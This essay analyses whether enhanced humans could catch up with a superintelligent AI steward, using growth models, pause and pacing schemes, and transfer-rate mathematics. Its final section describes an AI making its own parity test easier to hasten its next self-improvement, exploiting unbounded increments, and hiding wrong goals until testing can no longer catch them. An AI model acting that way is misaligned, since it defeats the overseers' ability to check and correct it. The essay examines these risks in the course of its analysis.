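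Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, hoped to keep humans and AI roughly equal and so looked for whatever would make humans improve more slowly. One obstacle Cortese identified is that people trying to improve a brain must work out which change would help and then find a way to make it in living tissue. An AI only has to work out which change would help, because modifying software is "as easy as rewriting words on a file".

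Engineers rarely know which of the billions of numbers in a modern AI model to change, so they train the model further and see what happens. Their main advantage over people trying to enhance humans is that they can copy the model, try a risky change on the copy, and go back to the original if it fails.

Cortese's other obstacle is personal identity rather than engineering. If surgeons rewired too much of a brain too quickly, the patient might wake up as a different person. Cortese compares this to replacing a large part of someone's cortex with another person's. People who care about surviving the process can therefore improve only as fast as they can without losing their sense of self. An AI need not share this worry, because it didn't evolve to fear death.

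### The horse, the bird and the steward

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that trying to keep humans level with AI is "doomed". They compare it to building a cyborg horse to race the Model T, and argue that the engineers would have lost even if they had started two to twenty years before the first mass-market car. They add that partial success could help AI instead. If scientists partly worked out how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might use the idea before biologists could finish the work.

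The analogy assumes that horse breeders and carmakers both have the technology of 1908, and that the breeders have a much harder task. This is a fair picture of human laboratories today. It would no longer apply if an AI steward that had already surpassed humans offered to enhance them, because the steward might have far more advanced technology than those laboratories do.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about interfaces still applies when an AI helps humans improve. They question whether it would matter that an implant let a person download experiences and run ten computers at once, when an AI can do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers. Any device that helps a person think is likely to be at least as useful to the AI, which doesn't have to fit it around a living brain. So the AI helper can shorten each round of human improvement, but the same inventions may also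 shorten its own rounds.

In a 2008 chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky compared enhancing humans to modifying a bird. He expected building a Boeing 747 from scratch to be easier than scaling up a bird or grafting jet engines onto one. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain that anyone enlarging the bird until it can carry passengers must also keep it alive and healthy throughout. The designers of a 747 can start from the principles of flight and ignore feathers.

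Yudkowsky argued that anyone able to upload a human brain and make the copy cleverer would already have more than they need to build an AI. Their computer would be powerful enough to simulate a brain in full detail, which takes far more computing power than the brain itself uses for thinking. By the time they could scan a brain finely enough to copy it, they would have had years of detailed pictures of neural circuits to study. And to make the copy cleverer, they would need to know how those circuits produce intelligence.

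Sotala and Yampolskiy offer an analogy that supports the opposite view. Someone who knows no architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design a new one that stays up. The analogy fits the first upload well, since copying a brain may not require understanding it. It fits later enhancements less well, because improving a brain requires understanding how it works, just as extending a house requires knowing which walls hold it up.

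Yudkowsky's bird argument is about which technology comes first. His doubt that enhanced humans would arrive before AI is no reason to think they could never equal it afterwards. He suggested that the 747 (AI), once built, could upgrade the bird (humans), which is what the steward proposes to do.

### A diver among dolphins

Uploading would free a human mind from slow nerves and a small skull, but nobody has come close to uploading a person. In 2024, a team led by Philip Shiu published a working model of a fruit fly's whole brain, based on a map of its wiring. The model has more than 125,000 heavily simplified neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly 700,000 times as many. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* describes uploading as harder and riskier than other routes because the other routes start with a brain that already works.

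In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Moravec (1992) argued that uploaded human minds would still lose to minds that had always lived in computers. He compared an upload to someone in a heavy diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. He reasoned that a human mind needs a body and surroundings, real or simulated, and soon begins to hallucinate without any sensation. Everything in the computer world would have to reach it in a familiar form, with data as books or treasure chests and other programs as animals, while the AIs would work with the data directly.

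Moravec thought that uploads would gradually give up their simulated bodies. They could begin by simulating only the details they noticed. They might then buy better mental processes from the AIs, one at a time, until nothing in their thinking depended on ever having had a body. He thought such a mind could compete with the AIs but could no longer be considered human.

He estimated that a human mind would fit into 10^15 bits, and that simulating a body and its surroundings might need a thousand times as much storage. Storage is not ability, but suppose as a worst case that this simulation makes uploads a thousand times less able than an AI on the same hardware. If the AI doubles its ability every year, as in the shared example, a factor of a thousand equals about ten years of progress. Uploads that improved at the same exponential rate would stay about ten years behind.

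For the gap to keep growing, uploads must also improve more slowly than the AI. One reason to expect this, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy, is that the human brain did not evolve to be easily modified, and there may be no workable set of changes that would greatly improve it. However, uploads could test simulated drugs and edits on copies of themselves, and restore the copies to their earlier state if something went wrong. That would remove much of the delay that trials cause, but the moral problem would remain, because a copy that suffers in a failed experiment is presumably a person too.

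Moravec's uploads also have to earn their memory and computing time in a market, where minds that produce too little shrink and disappear. A generous steward could remove that pressure. People could then decide for themselves whether to remain human and keep their simulated bodies, even though this would make them slower and less capable.

Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, groups uploads with AI rather than with biological humans, because both can run on faster hardware, copy themselves and pass on skills. Cortese hoped to give humans these advantages gradually, by replacing the brain's parts one at a time with simulated ones so that people would keep their sense of self. This would remove the physical obstacle he described but not the psychological one, because an upload that rewrote itself overnight could lose its identity just as a patient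 could.

### What "500 times faster" means

The best-known comparison of the two growth rates comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which estimates that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. It is easy to read this as a claim that AI minds are improving 500 times faster than human ones, but the estimate concerns the total amount of thinking available for research. For AI, it combines two trends:

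- The cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year.
- The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year.

Multiplied together, these factors allow the number of AI workers at a given ability level to grow 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400 per cent. That is about 600 times the growth rate of human research effort, which is about 4 per cent a year.

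The ratio looks less extreme in doubling times. At these rates, AI research effort doubles about every eleven weeks and human research effort about every eighteen years, so AI effort doubles roughly 80 times as fast. If individual ability grew at these rates, humans would fall behind by 0.99 years per year, compared with 0.9 in the shared example, where the AI doubles only ten times as fast. Once the AI is improving much faster than humans, a further increase in its speed adds little to the time lag.

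Neither rate measures individual ability. The 25-fold figure assumes that all progress goes into running more AI workers rather than smarter ones. The paper describes this assumption as too cautious, since developers could choose to run fewer but smarter models, and estimates that improvements made after a model's initial training could raise the figure to 75-fold. The 4 per cent figure for humans reflects the number of researchers and their productivity, not enhancement.

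The paper also predicted slower growth in training. It projected that the largest training runs would grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on power and other resources, and that better algorithms would contribute a further factor of 1,000. Over a decade, the two together would multiply effective training compute about fivefold a year, half the earlier rate. These trends are weak evidence of how fast a steward would grow centuries from now.

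More AI workers can still widen the gap in ability by working on better AI, but they could equally work on enhancing humans. A steward with a billion AI researchers could assign half of them to human enhancement, so rapid growth in AI labour would also increase the help available to humans. That help would be most useful where progress depends on thinking, and less useful where it depends on waiting for children to grow up.

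The 4 per cent would not last if uploads arrived. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expected that people could copy uploads quickly and cheaply, so their numbers would soar. Human cognitive labour could then grow as fast as people built computers to run them. But the copies would be no cleverer than the original person, so a million of them could do a great deal of research and still be unable to follow an idea that was beyond that person.

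Small differences in researchers' ability can matter more than differences in how many researchers there are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that researchers vary only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. The few IQ points gained from embryo selection might therefore matter more than they seem to, at least if they increased the number of these exceptional researchers.

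### Which delays could a steward remove?

The table gives rough guesses of how long one round of improvement would take on each route, assuming the steward solves the scientific problems but can't hurry the people themselves.

| Route | One round without a steward | One round with a steward | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | 20 to 30 years | about 20 years | growing up |
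| Gene editing in adults | 5 to 10 years | 1 to 3 years | brain tissue changing, and learning to use it |
| Brain implants | about 5 years | several months | surgery and practice |
| Uploads | none exist | days to months | testing, and getting used to the change |
| AI | months | weeks to months | training and new hardware |

A steward could remove most of our ignorance. It might know which genetic variants matter, how the brain stores what it learns, and which implant would do the most good. It could also shorten trials by simulating patients, although a simulation accurate enough to replace a patient might itself be a mind that the trial could harm.

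Childhood would be harder to shorten. Even if a steward could make a body mature in five years, the child would still have to gather experience at the speed of a biological brain. Yudkowsky cites a finding that people need at least ten years of effort to become outstanding in any field. Better teaching and better brains might shorten that, but it is hard to see how they could cut it to a month.

Shortening the humans' rounds of improvement will not be enough if the AI's rounds are still shorter. Suppose that both sides gain the same proportion in each round and that the AI completes one every month. Humans with twenty-year rounds fall another 0.996 years behind the AI each year. Even if the steward cuts their rounds to one year, which would be a remarkable achievement for medicine, they still fall another 0.92 years behind each year. They stop falling further behind only if their rounds become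 as short as the AI's, or if they gain enough more from each round to make up for its extra length. Of the routes in the table, only uploading seems able to achieve either.

A steward cannot make nerve fibres carry signals at the speed of light, but it may be able to upload people's minds to hardware that does not need nerve fibres. The limits of living tissue would then be permanent only for people who keep it. Some people will refuse to upload, perhaps because they doubt that an upload would really be them or because they like having a body. A steward that respected their choice would have to let them fall behind.

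People who accepted enhancement would still be limited by how fast a person can change and remain the same person. Nobody knows how fast that is. A newborn changes enormously in the twenty years it takes to become an adult, yet most adults still think of the child as themselves. An upload that ran a hundred times faster might change that much in about ten weeks and keep its sense of self. But if the AI also ran faster, and had no self it wanted to preserve, it could make larger changes in that time.

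This matters less if people can take over improvements the AI has already worked out, because they then have much less to do. A person who must discover every improvement may never match the AI's pace, even as an upload.

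## Could the AI's own advances carry humans along?

In the shared example, the AI becomes about a thousand times as able in the ten years after it makes the offer. It would be odd if it got no better at enhancing people in that time. But the two independent curves imply that it doesn't, because human ability doubles every ten years whether the AI's ability is 10 or 10,240.

If a more able AI steward can also enhance people faster, its growth raises human ability as well as the level humans are trying to reach. Humans could then end up closer to the AI, further away, or at a constant fraction of its ability.

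### Humans and AI improving each other

Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, predicted a "positive feedback loop of mutual enhancement" between humans and AI. A person would use AI to simulate a change to their own genes, refine it through further simulation, and then make it. The change would make them cleverer and so better at designing the next one, and better AI would make the simulations more useful. Pearce expected enhancement through reproduction alone to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, so he put more hope in adults who edited their own genes and added computer chips to their brains.

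One of his examples shows why they would need the help. Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. A person who made the same change might try to offset the added sensitivity by altering a second gene that dulls pain, but that edit could have its own side effects. There would soon be too many possible combinations for anyone to work through without powerful software.

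The AI in Pearce's loop is a tool, and humans drive the process. A steward is long past the point where human help makes much difference to its own improvement, so almost all the enhancement would go from the steward to humans. Even a mutual loop would not necessarily close the gap. If it doubled both growth rates in the shared example, the AI would double every six months and the humans every five years. The humans would still fall another 0.9 years behind each year.

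### Doing research together

A more recent proposal keeps humans involved in improving the AI. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, argue that developers should stop trying to remove people from AI research and should build AI that is good at doing research with them. Developers would test models on the skills of a research partner, from choosing a problem to working out why a method failed, much as they already test them on coding. They would then train the models to do better. Weston and Foerster expect joint research to be faster than leaving the AI to improve itself, because humans and AI are good at different things. They also think it would be safer, because people could steer the work at every step.

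They use "co-superintelligence" to mean AI helping humans gain abilities and knowledge beyond their current ones. This sounds like the steward's offer, but most of their plan is joint research, and working with a superior partner does not make someone its equal. People score higher on a vocabulary test when they have a dictionary, but they lose most of that gain without it. A team's results are also a poor measure of its human members, because any team that includes the AI can do at least what the AI can do alone, even if the humans contribute nothing.

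Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace humans in more and more areas, and successful joint research to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. In December 2025 they thought there was still time before AI overtook humans at AI research. Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI came only six months later. Weston and Foerster's proposal might make the resulting steward more likely to be a good one, but its human partners would still be far behind it when it made its offer.

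### A model borrowed from economics

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which followers adopt a leader's technology while the leader keeps improving it. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) begins with American farmers, among whom the more educated tended to adopt new products and methods earlier because they could judge from farm journals and the radio which ones were likely to be profitable. A less educated farmer was wise to wait until a friend had tried the new method successfully.

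In their model, followers improve at a rate proportional to the remaining gap. With the AI as the leader and enhanced humans as the followers:

dH/dt = c(A − H)

The constant c is the transfer rate, the share of the remaining gap that humans close each year by adopting advances the AI has already made. If c is 0.1 and the gap is 100 points, humans are gaining ten points a year. Humans gain faster when the gap is wider because there is more to adopt.

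This model is only an illustration when applied to minds. Nelson and Phelps wrote about economies, and they called their models "excessively simple". Nobody has measured a transfer rate between an AI and human brains, and the value of 0.1 is invented.

Suppose the AI grows exponentially at a rate g. Humans who are very far behind face a gap many times their own size, so they grow by a larger percentage than the AI and the ratio H/A rises. Their percentage growth slows as they get closer, until it equals the AI's. At that point human ability also grows at the rate g, so gH = c(A − H), and therefore:

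H/A = c/(c + g)

An AI that doubles its level every year has a g of 0.69. If c is 0.1, humans settle at about 13 per cent of the AI's level, which puts them three years behind. In year 10 of the shared example they reach about 1,290, compared with 2 if they improved on their own. They stay three years behind, but the gap in points keeps doubling every year.

The table keeps c at 0.1 and changes only the AI's growth.

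| AI's growth | g | Humans settle at | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every month | 8.3 | 1% of its level | 6 months |
| Doubles every year | 0.69 | 13% | 3 years |
| Doubles every five years | 0.14 | 42% | 6.3 years |
| About 2 per cent a year | 0.02 | 83% | 9.1 years |
| None | 0 | 100% | none in the end |

Humans trail a faster-growing AI by less time than a slower-growing one, but they have a smaller share of its ability, so a short lag again doesn't mean that they have nearly caught up.

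To do much better, humans would need a far higher transfer rate. With c at 0.1, they would take about seven years to halve the gap if the AI stopped improving. To settle at half the level of an AI that doubles every year, they would need a rate that halves a fixed gap in one year. To settle at 90 per cent, they would need to halve it in about six weeks, and for 99 per cent, in less than four days.

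Nelson and Phelps found that the gap closes completely if the leader stops improving, even if followers adopt its technology slowly. If the leader keeps improving but its growth is slower than exponential, the ratio between the two levels can still approach one. For example, if the AI gained ten points a year, humans with a transfer rate of 0.1 would settle 100 points, or ten years, behind it, and those 100 points would become a smaller and smaller fraction of the AI's level.

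If the AI's growth rate keeps rising, the ratio of human to AI ability falls towards zero. In the earlier example, where improvement speeds up with the square of ability, the AI's ability becomes infinite after 1.4 years. With the same transfer rate, human ability has reached only about 17 when the AI's passes a million.

The humans' own research makes little difference in this model. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) gives a more general formula for followers who also make their own discoveries. If humans could double their level every ten years without any help, adding this growth to the transfer from the AI would mean they end up at 14 per cent of the AI's level instead of 13.

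### Slow treatments and distant leaders

The 13 per cent figure depends on some of the AI's advances reaching humans almost immediately. A transfer rate of 0.1 means that an advance takes ten years to arrive on average, but a few arrive within weeks. These early arrivals matter a lot because, when the AI doubles every year, most of its ability is recent. Once the ratio has settled, about two thirds of the humans' ability comes from AI advances of the previous three years.

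If every advance took exactly ten years to arrive, humans would be ten doublings behind and would have about 0.1 per cent of the AI's ability. Nelson and Phelps also considered a fixed delay but found it unreasonable, because followers should adopt a technology sooner when it is more profitable. But surgery, practice and childhood take time no matter how profitable the enhancement is, so a more realistic model would combine a minimum delay with gradual adoption after it.

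If the AI doubles every year, each year of minimum delay halves the humans' share. A one-year minimum reduces it from 13 per cent to 6 per cent, and a five-year minimum reduces it to 0.4 per cent. If every advance were delayed twenty years while a child grew up, humans would settle at about one eight-millionth of the AI's level, even though they would be growing as fast as the AI.

The model also assumes that humans learn more from the AI the further ahead it is. A beginner at an advanced lecture might have more to learn than anyone else in the room and still leave with nothing. Benhabib and Spiegel compared the original model with one in which adoption becomes harder as the leader pulls away:

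dH/dt = c(A − H) × H/A

The extra factor, H/A, is close to one when humans are nearly level with the AI and close to zero when they are far behind. It prevents humans from growing faster than the rate c, however much they have left to adopt. If the AI's growth rate, g, is below c, the ratio settles at 1 − g/c. For an AI growing at 2 per cent a year, this gives 80 per cent, nearly the same as before. But if the AI doubles every year, the ratio falls towards zero instead of settling at 13 per cent, and humans fall about 0.86 years further behind each year.

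Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two models on the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, with the United States as the leader, and the second fit the data better. They estimated that a country's people needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep up with American productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 dropped further behind over the next 35 years.

Most of the countries below the threshold later rose above it because their people received more schooling. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. A steward might similarly improve people's ability to learn before anything else. Pearce's loop could help here, since each gain in human ability might raise the transfer rate and so make the next gain easier. If the transfer rate rose without limit while the AI's growth rate did not, the ratio would approach one. But nobody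 knows whether cleverer brains would accept further changes any faster.

The comparison with countries may also be too pessimistic. Farmers have to understand a new method to use it, but a medical treatment can work on a patient who doesn't understand it, just as vaccines work on dogs. If the steward does all the difficult work of adapting its advances to people, being far ahead of them may not slow the transfer much. The gap would matter more for abilities that people have to learn than for changes a surgeon can make.

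### What could carry over to a brain?

American farmers could adopt new methods that had already worked on other farms. But no known human brain works at the AI's level, so the steward would have to invent the methods it passed on.

Some of an AI's advances would be easy to share. Suppose an AI doctor studies the records of every patient in a country and finds early signs of a rare disease. It can teach those signs to human doctors, but it cannot teach the doctors to read fifty million records, which is what made it a better doctor. In general, people can learn many of an AI's results without being able to use the method that produced them.

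An algorithm may have no counterpart in a brain. For example, a new training method might change how an AI adjusts billions of numbers after each mistake, but a surgeon has no comparable way to adjust all the connections in a brain at once.

This objection is stronger against copying the AI's algorithms than against receiving its help. The steward could design improvements suited to neurons instead of using its own methods, and people wouldn't have to understand those improvements. In principle, it could replace a neuron with a circuit that did the same job and then improve the circuit. But any improvement that leaves the brain in place must work within the brain's limits.

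The transfer model can include this problem. If only a share s of the AI's level has any equivalent in a brain, humans are closing the gap to sA instead of to A, and the ratio settles at:

H/A = sc/(c + g)

If s is one half, humans settle at 6 per cent of the level of an AI that doubles every year. Even if the AI stopped improving, they would end up at half its level, no matter how fast the transfer was. If s keeps falling because the AI's newest methods are less and less like anything a brain can do, the human level falls towards zero as a fraction of the AI's.

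### Merging with the machine

A person could remove these limits by giving up the biological brain. Chalmers expected that anyone who wanted to match the machines would probably have to do this eventually. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he describes a gradual method in which a tiny device attaches to a neuron, learns to imitate it, and takes its place. The device then does the same to the next neuron, until none are left. In another method, scientists freeze the brain, record its structure layer by layer, and load the results into a computer.

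If every replacement were perfect, the person would behave exactly as before, so replacement alone would not make anyone smarter. But it might let the steward use far more of its own methods on the mind. Chalmers has no settled view on whether an upload would be the same person as the original, and would hesitate before accepting a method that destroyed the brain.

People who want to keep their brains could connect them to computers. The usual objection is that the computer would soon do nearly all the thinking. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis put the brain's capacity at 10^16 operations a second, based on about 10^11 neurons, each with about 10^4 connections that signal at most ten times a second. He calculated that a hand-held machine storing one bit on each atom could perform about 10^40 operations a second. A brain attached to such a machine would contribute one part in a trillion trillion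 of the combined processing. De Garis therefore thought opponents of these machines would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and a pure machine.

He expected one bit per atom by about 2020, which was far too optimistic. A count of operations is also not a measure of intelligence. But the objection holds with much smaller numbers. If the machine did only a thousand times as much as the brain, the brain would still contribute just 0.1 per cent of the total.

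Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, reached a similar conclusion. Hawking had recommended genetic engineering and direct links between brains and computers. Kurzweil rejected genetic engineering as too slow but strongly supported the links, and suggested making them with microscopic robots that would communicate wirelessly with neurons. He thought the links would let humans keep pace for only a couple of decades, and that the biological part of the mind would ultimately be trivial. He saw machine intelligence as ultimately derived from human intelligence, so he did not consider this a defeat.

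If someone's brain is connected to a machine as capable as the AI, the combination matches the AI, even if the brain contributes only a billionth of the total ability. The objection that the biological part would be tiny does cast doubt on whether the human has caught up, or only the attached machine.

A person merged with a machine may not match the AI if the brain still has to do some of the thinking. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that any part of the brain that was still biological would be slow and would hold the person back. The part of a task that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole task can go, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If 1 per cent of the work has to go through the brain, a merged person can never think more than a hundred times as fast as an unaided one, however fast the machine is.

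A merged person could keep up with an AI whose speed doubles every year only if the brain's share of the work halved every year. If we treat ability in the shared example as speed, the AI is 10,240 times as fast as an unenhanced human in year 10. To match it, the merged person's brain would have to do less than 0.01 per cent of the work, or under six seconds of a task that would take an unaided person a whole waking day. If the brain's share could shrink to a millionth but no further, the person would keep up for about seventeen years, close to Kurzweil's couple of decades.

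To keep up, merged people would therefore have to do almost all of their thinking outside their brains. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest a possible way out, in which an artificial extension could use the same basic architecture as the brain and gradually integrate with it. The original tissue would still become a small part of the whole, but the rest would work in much the same way, as if the person had grown more brain. Such a person might remain roughly human and keep their original values.

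They contrast this with connecting a brain to programs very unlike it, which could change how the original brain works and what the person values. They also report Bostrom's speculation that people might hand over so many skills to unconscious modules that they would stop experiencing anything. People who did so could outcompete those who refused. A steward could protect people from having to compete for work or computing power, but anyone determined to match the AI would still have a reason to accept the modules.

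An extension modelled on the brain could be electronic, so it might avoid the limits of slow nerves and skull size. It would still have any weaknesses in the brain's design. The AI could use that design or any better one, so a person with this extension would match the AI only if no better design existed. Sotala and Yampolskiy's suggestion addresses the worry about remaining human better than the worry about falling behind.

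At the opposite extreme, their survey includes a proposal to link AI and human brains so directly that the two meld into one entity. Someone who merged with the steward itself would no longer have a separate AI to catch up with. People who want to stay separate and recognisably human can raise their transfer rate only up to a limit. To get closer than that, they would need the AI to grow more slowly, and only the steward can decide that.

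## How would a pause in the AI's growth work, and how long would it have to last?

To let humans catch up, a steward could stop improving itself until they did, which would be a full pause. Under pacing, it would keep improving, but only at a rate humans could follow. With alternating steps, it would improve a little, wait for humans to recover the lost ground, and then improve again.

People would need to know whether the pause stopped only improvements to the AI's design or also growth in its computers and copies. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026, recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, governments hold AI at the level of top human experts from the mid-2030s. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, explained in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the AIs think about 100 times as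 fast as people and that their number doubles once or twice a year. Together they get more done every year, even though no single AI gets cleverer. A steward could also pull ahead without changing its design, by building more computers and running more copies of itself. Suppose first that it stops doing this too, so that its ability stays the same.

### Waiting for humans to arrive

In the shared example, the AI starts at 10 and doubles every year, while humans start at 1 and double every ten years. If the AI stops on the day of the offer, humans need 3.32 doublings to match it, which takes 33 years. If it grows for ten years first, it stops at 10,240, when the humans are at 2. They then need another 12.3 doublings, or 123 years. If the AI stops after T years, the wait in years is:

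W = 33.2 + 9T

So for each year the AI delays its pause, the pause must last nine years longer. Humans need ten years of work to match the extra doubling, and one of those years passes while the AI is still growing.

These people get no help from the AI. If it helped them at a transfer rate of 0.1 a year, they would catch up much faster once it stopped growing. Even if they started from nothing, they would reach 90 per cent of its level in about 23 years and 99 per cent in about 46. Each further tenfold reduction in the gap would take another 23 years, so the gap would never close completely. A steward that promised to wait "until humans arrive" would therefore have to specify how close counts as arriving.

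In this model, the wait hardly depends on how far ahead the AI was when it stopped, because humans gain more each year the further behind they are. In Benhabib and Spiegel's other model, followers find it harder to learn from a distant leader, so the wait depends more on the AI's lead. The table compares how long humans would take to reach 90 per cent of the AI's level in each model, using a transfer rate of 0.1 in both.

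| How humans improve | AI stops at once, at 10 | AI stops after ten years, at 10,240 |
|---|---|---|
| On their own, doubling every ten years | 32 years | 122 years |
| By transfer that works equally well at any distance | 22 years | 22 years |
| By transfer that works less well from far behind | 44 years | 104 years |

If transfer works equally well at any distance, a steward that stops growing immediately saves people no time and leaves them at 9 instead of about 9,200. Under either of the other assumptions, ten more years of growth adds 60 to 90 years to the wait. A steward would want to know which assumption was true before choosing when to stop.

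A pause also makes slow treatments much less of a handicap. If each advance takes twenty years to reach people, they fall too far behind to catch up with an AI that doubles every year. If the AI has stopped growing, the same delay only adds about twenty years to the wait.

The humans' own research, which made little difference while the AI was doubling every year, matters more during a pause. If they could double every ten years by themselves and also receive transfers from a stopped AI, they would go from almost nothing to parity in about 12 years, and then pass the AI. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the steward would already have offered them many of the discoveries they made along the way.

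Keeping up after the pause ends is the harder problem. Suppose humans have waited 46 years to reach 99 per cent of the AI's level, and the AI then resumes doubling every year. If humans still depend on a transfer rate of 0.1, they fall to about half its level within a year and to 14 per cent within five. A full pause leads to lasting parity only if the AI never resumes growing, or if humans have by then learned to improve as fast as it does.

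### What pacing would cost

Pacing avoids this relapse because the AI never grows faster than humans can follow. The transfer model gives its speed limit. If p is the share of the AI's level at which people want to stay, the AI's growth rate can be at most:

g = c(1 − p)/p

With c at 0.1, the AI can double only every 62 years if humans are to stay at 90 per cent of its level, or about every 7 years if they are to stay at 50 per cent. In the table, the AI starts at 10 and humans start at the chosen share.

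| Humans stay at | AI doubles every | AI after a century | Humans after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 years | 220,000 | 110,000 |
| 75% | 21 years | 280 | 210 |
| 90% | 62 years | 30 | 27 |
| 99% | 686 years | 11 | 11 |

After a century, people who accepted half the AI's level would be about four thousand times as able as people who insisted on 90 per cent. The looser limit should therefore appeal to anyone who mainly wants to understand more of the world. Someone who mainly dislikes living under a superior mind might still prefer the tighter limit, even though it would mean giving up most of the ability they could have had.

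Pacing the AI would also delay its discoveries. An AI that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but one that doubles every 62 years takes about 620 years to grow as much. If only an AI at that level could cure some disease, pacing at 90 per cent would delay the cure by about six centuries.

The steward could make this slowdown smaller by getting better at enhancing people, since the speed limit rises in proportion to the transfer rate. If humans could close the gap ten times as fast, the AI could double every six years and still keep them at 90 per cent. Without any transfer, it would have to slow to the humans' own rate of one doubling every ten years just to keep the ratio from getting worse.

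AI companies already discuss pacing, but for a different purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejected stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A steward with decisive power would have no rivals to fear, so it could pause for as long as it liked. Amodei's other reason, that AI brings great benefits, would still count against a long pause.

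### One step at a time

Cortese proposed alternating steps in 2014. In his scheme, the AI divides its self-improvement into increments and, for each one, does the following:

1. It raises its own intelligence by one increment.
2. It devises a test, somewhat like the Turing test, of whether humans are as intelligent as it now is.
3. It works out how to raise human intelligence by changing people's nervous systems, and does so until they pass.
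4. Only then does it take the next increment.

Cortese wanted the AI to treat enhancing humans as a problem it had to solve before its own next improvement, just as it might have to design a better chip. Everyone would then be superintelligent only compared with their own past selves. He also expected many minds of equal ability to find more reliable answers than a single superior mind, because they could work independently and then argue about the results.

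The transfer model gives a rough idea of how long each round would take. Suppose humans are at 90 per cent of the AI's level when the AI doubles its ability almost instantly. They drop to 45 per cent, and with a transfer rate of 0.1 they need about 17 years to get back to 90. If the AI instead grew smoothly at the same average speed, doubling every 17 years, humans would stay at 71 per cent. Alternating steps give them a slightly higher average, about 74 per cent, and bring them near parity at the end of each round, but leave them at less than half the AI's level at the start.

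Cortese set no limit on the size of an increment, and an AI could exploit this. If the AI made a single thousandfold leap, humans would fall to less than 0.1 per cent of its level but recover to 90 per cent in 23 years. Reaching the same level by ten doublings would take about 170 years. To grow quickly while obeying the rule, an AI would therefore take enormous steps and leave people far behind for most of each round. This would work less well if humans had to improve on their own, because the AI would then have to wait a century after a thousandfold leap.

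With small steps, the scheme becomes much like pacing. If each step raised the AI's ability by 10 per cent, humans would never fall below about 82 per cent of the AI's ability and would recover in six years. The AI's ability would then double about every 43 years.

Developers have begun to consider a much weaker kind of pause. In November 2026, Amodei proposed that after training a significantly more capable model, a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. In this model, a 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using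 the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reached a similar result in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He estimated that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Delaying one large training run by six weeks, without stopping other research, would gain only two or three days. Häggström (2026) was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's position to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading Amodei's figures, he thought he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50.

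These proposals are meant to make AI safer, and they wouldn't produce parity. But they show that a steward could wait after every improvement and still slow down very little. Suppose it doubled its ability over a year, stopped completely for 90 days, and then repeated the process. With a transfer rate of 0.1, humans would have about 15 per cent of its level, compared with 13 per cent if it never waited. Humans might not have recovered by the time a fixed wait ends, whereas Cortese's wait lasts until they pass the test.

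### Who decides when humans have caught up?

In Cortese's scheme, the AI has to wait until humans pass a test that it devises itself. If it treats enhancing them as a step towards its own next improvement, it could reach that improvement sooner by making the test easier. It could leave out the abilities in which it was furthest ahead, without resorting to trick questions or false marks.

People could check part of such a test. Some problems are hard to solve but have answers that are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a very large number or writing a proof that a computer can verify. If the AI solves one, people know it has that ability, even if they could never have solved the problem themselves. But if it fails, they can't tell whether it lacked the ability or held back. The test can therefore give them a minimum for the AI's ability, but they need a maximum to be sure that it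 has no important ability they lack, and so that they have caught up.

If humans wrote the test, the AI could not choose only convenient questions. However, people at half its level might not think to test for abilities they had never encountered.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a capable AI with the wrong goals might recognise that they were wrong and hide them until it no longer had to, so developers today can't rely on testing to find the fault in time. People under a steward would have even less chance of detecting wrong goals in it, because it would be further ahead of them than any AI that developers test now.

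People might do better by rechecking old tests. Once they had risen from 45 to 90 per cent of the AI's level, they could go back over the test they had just passed and look for abilities it had missed. If they found any, they would know not to trust the next test. This works only if the treatment has made them cleverer. It works best when the AI grows in small steps, because after a thousandfold leap it would be 23 years before anyone could find what the test had missed.

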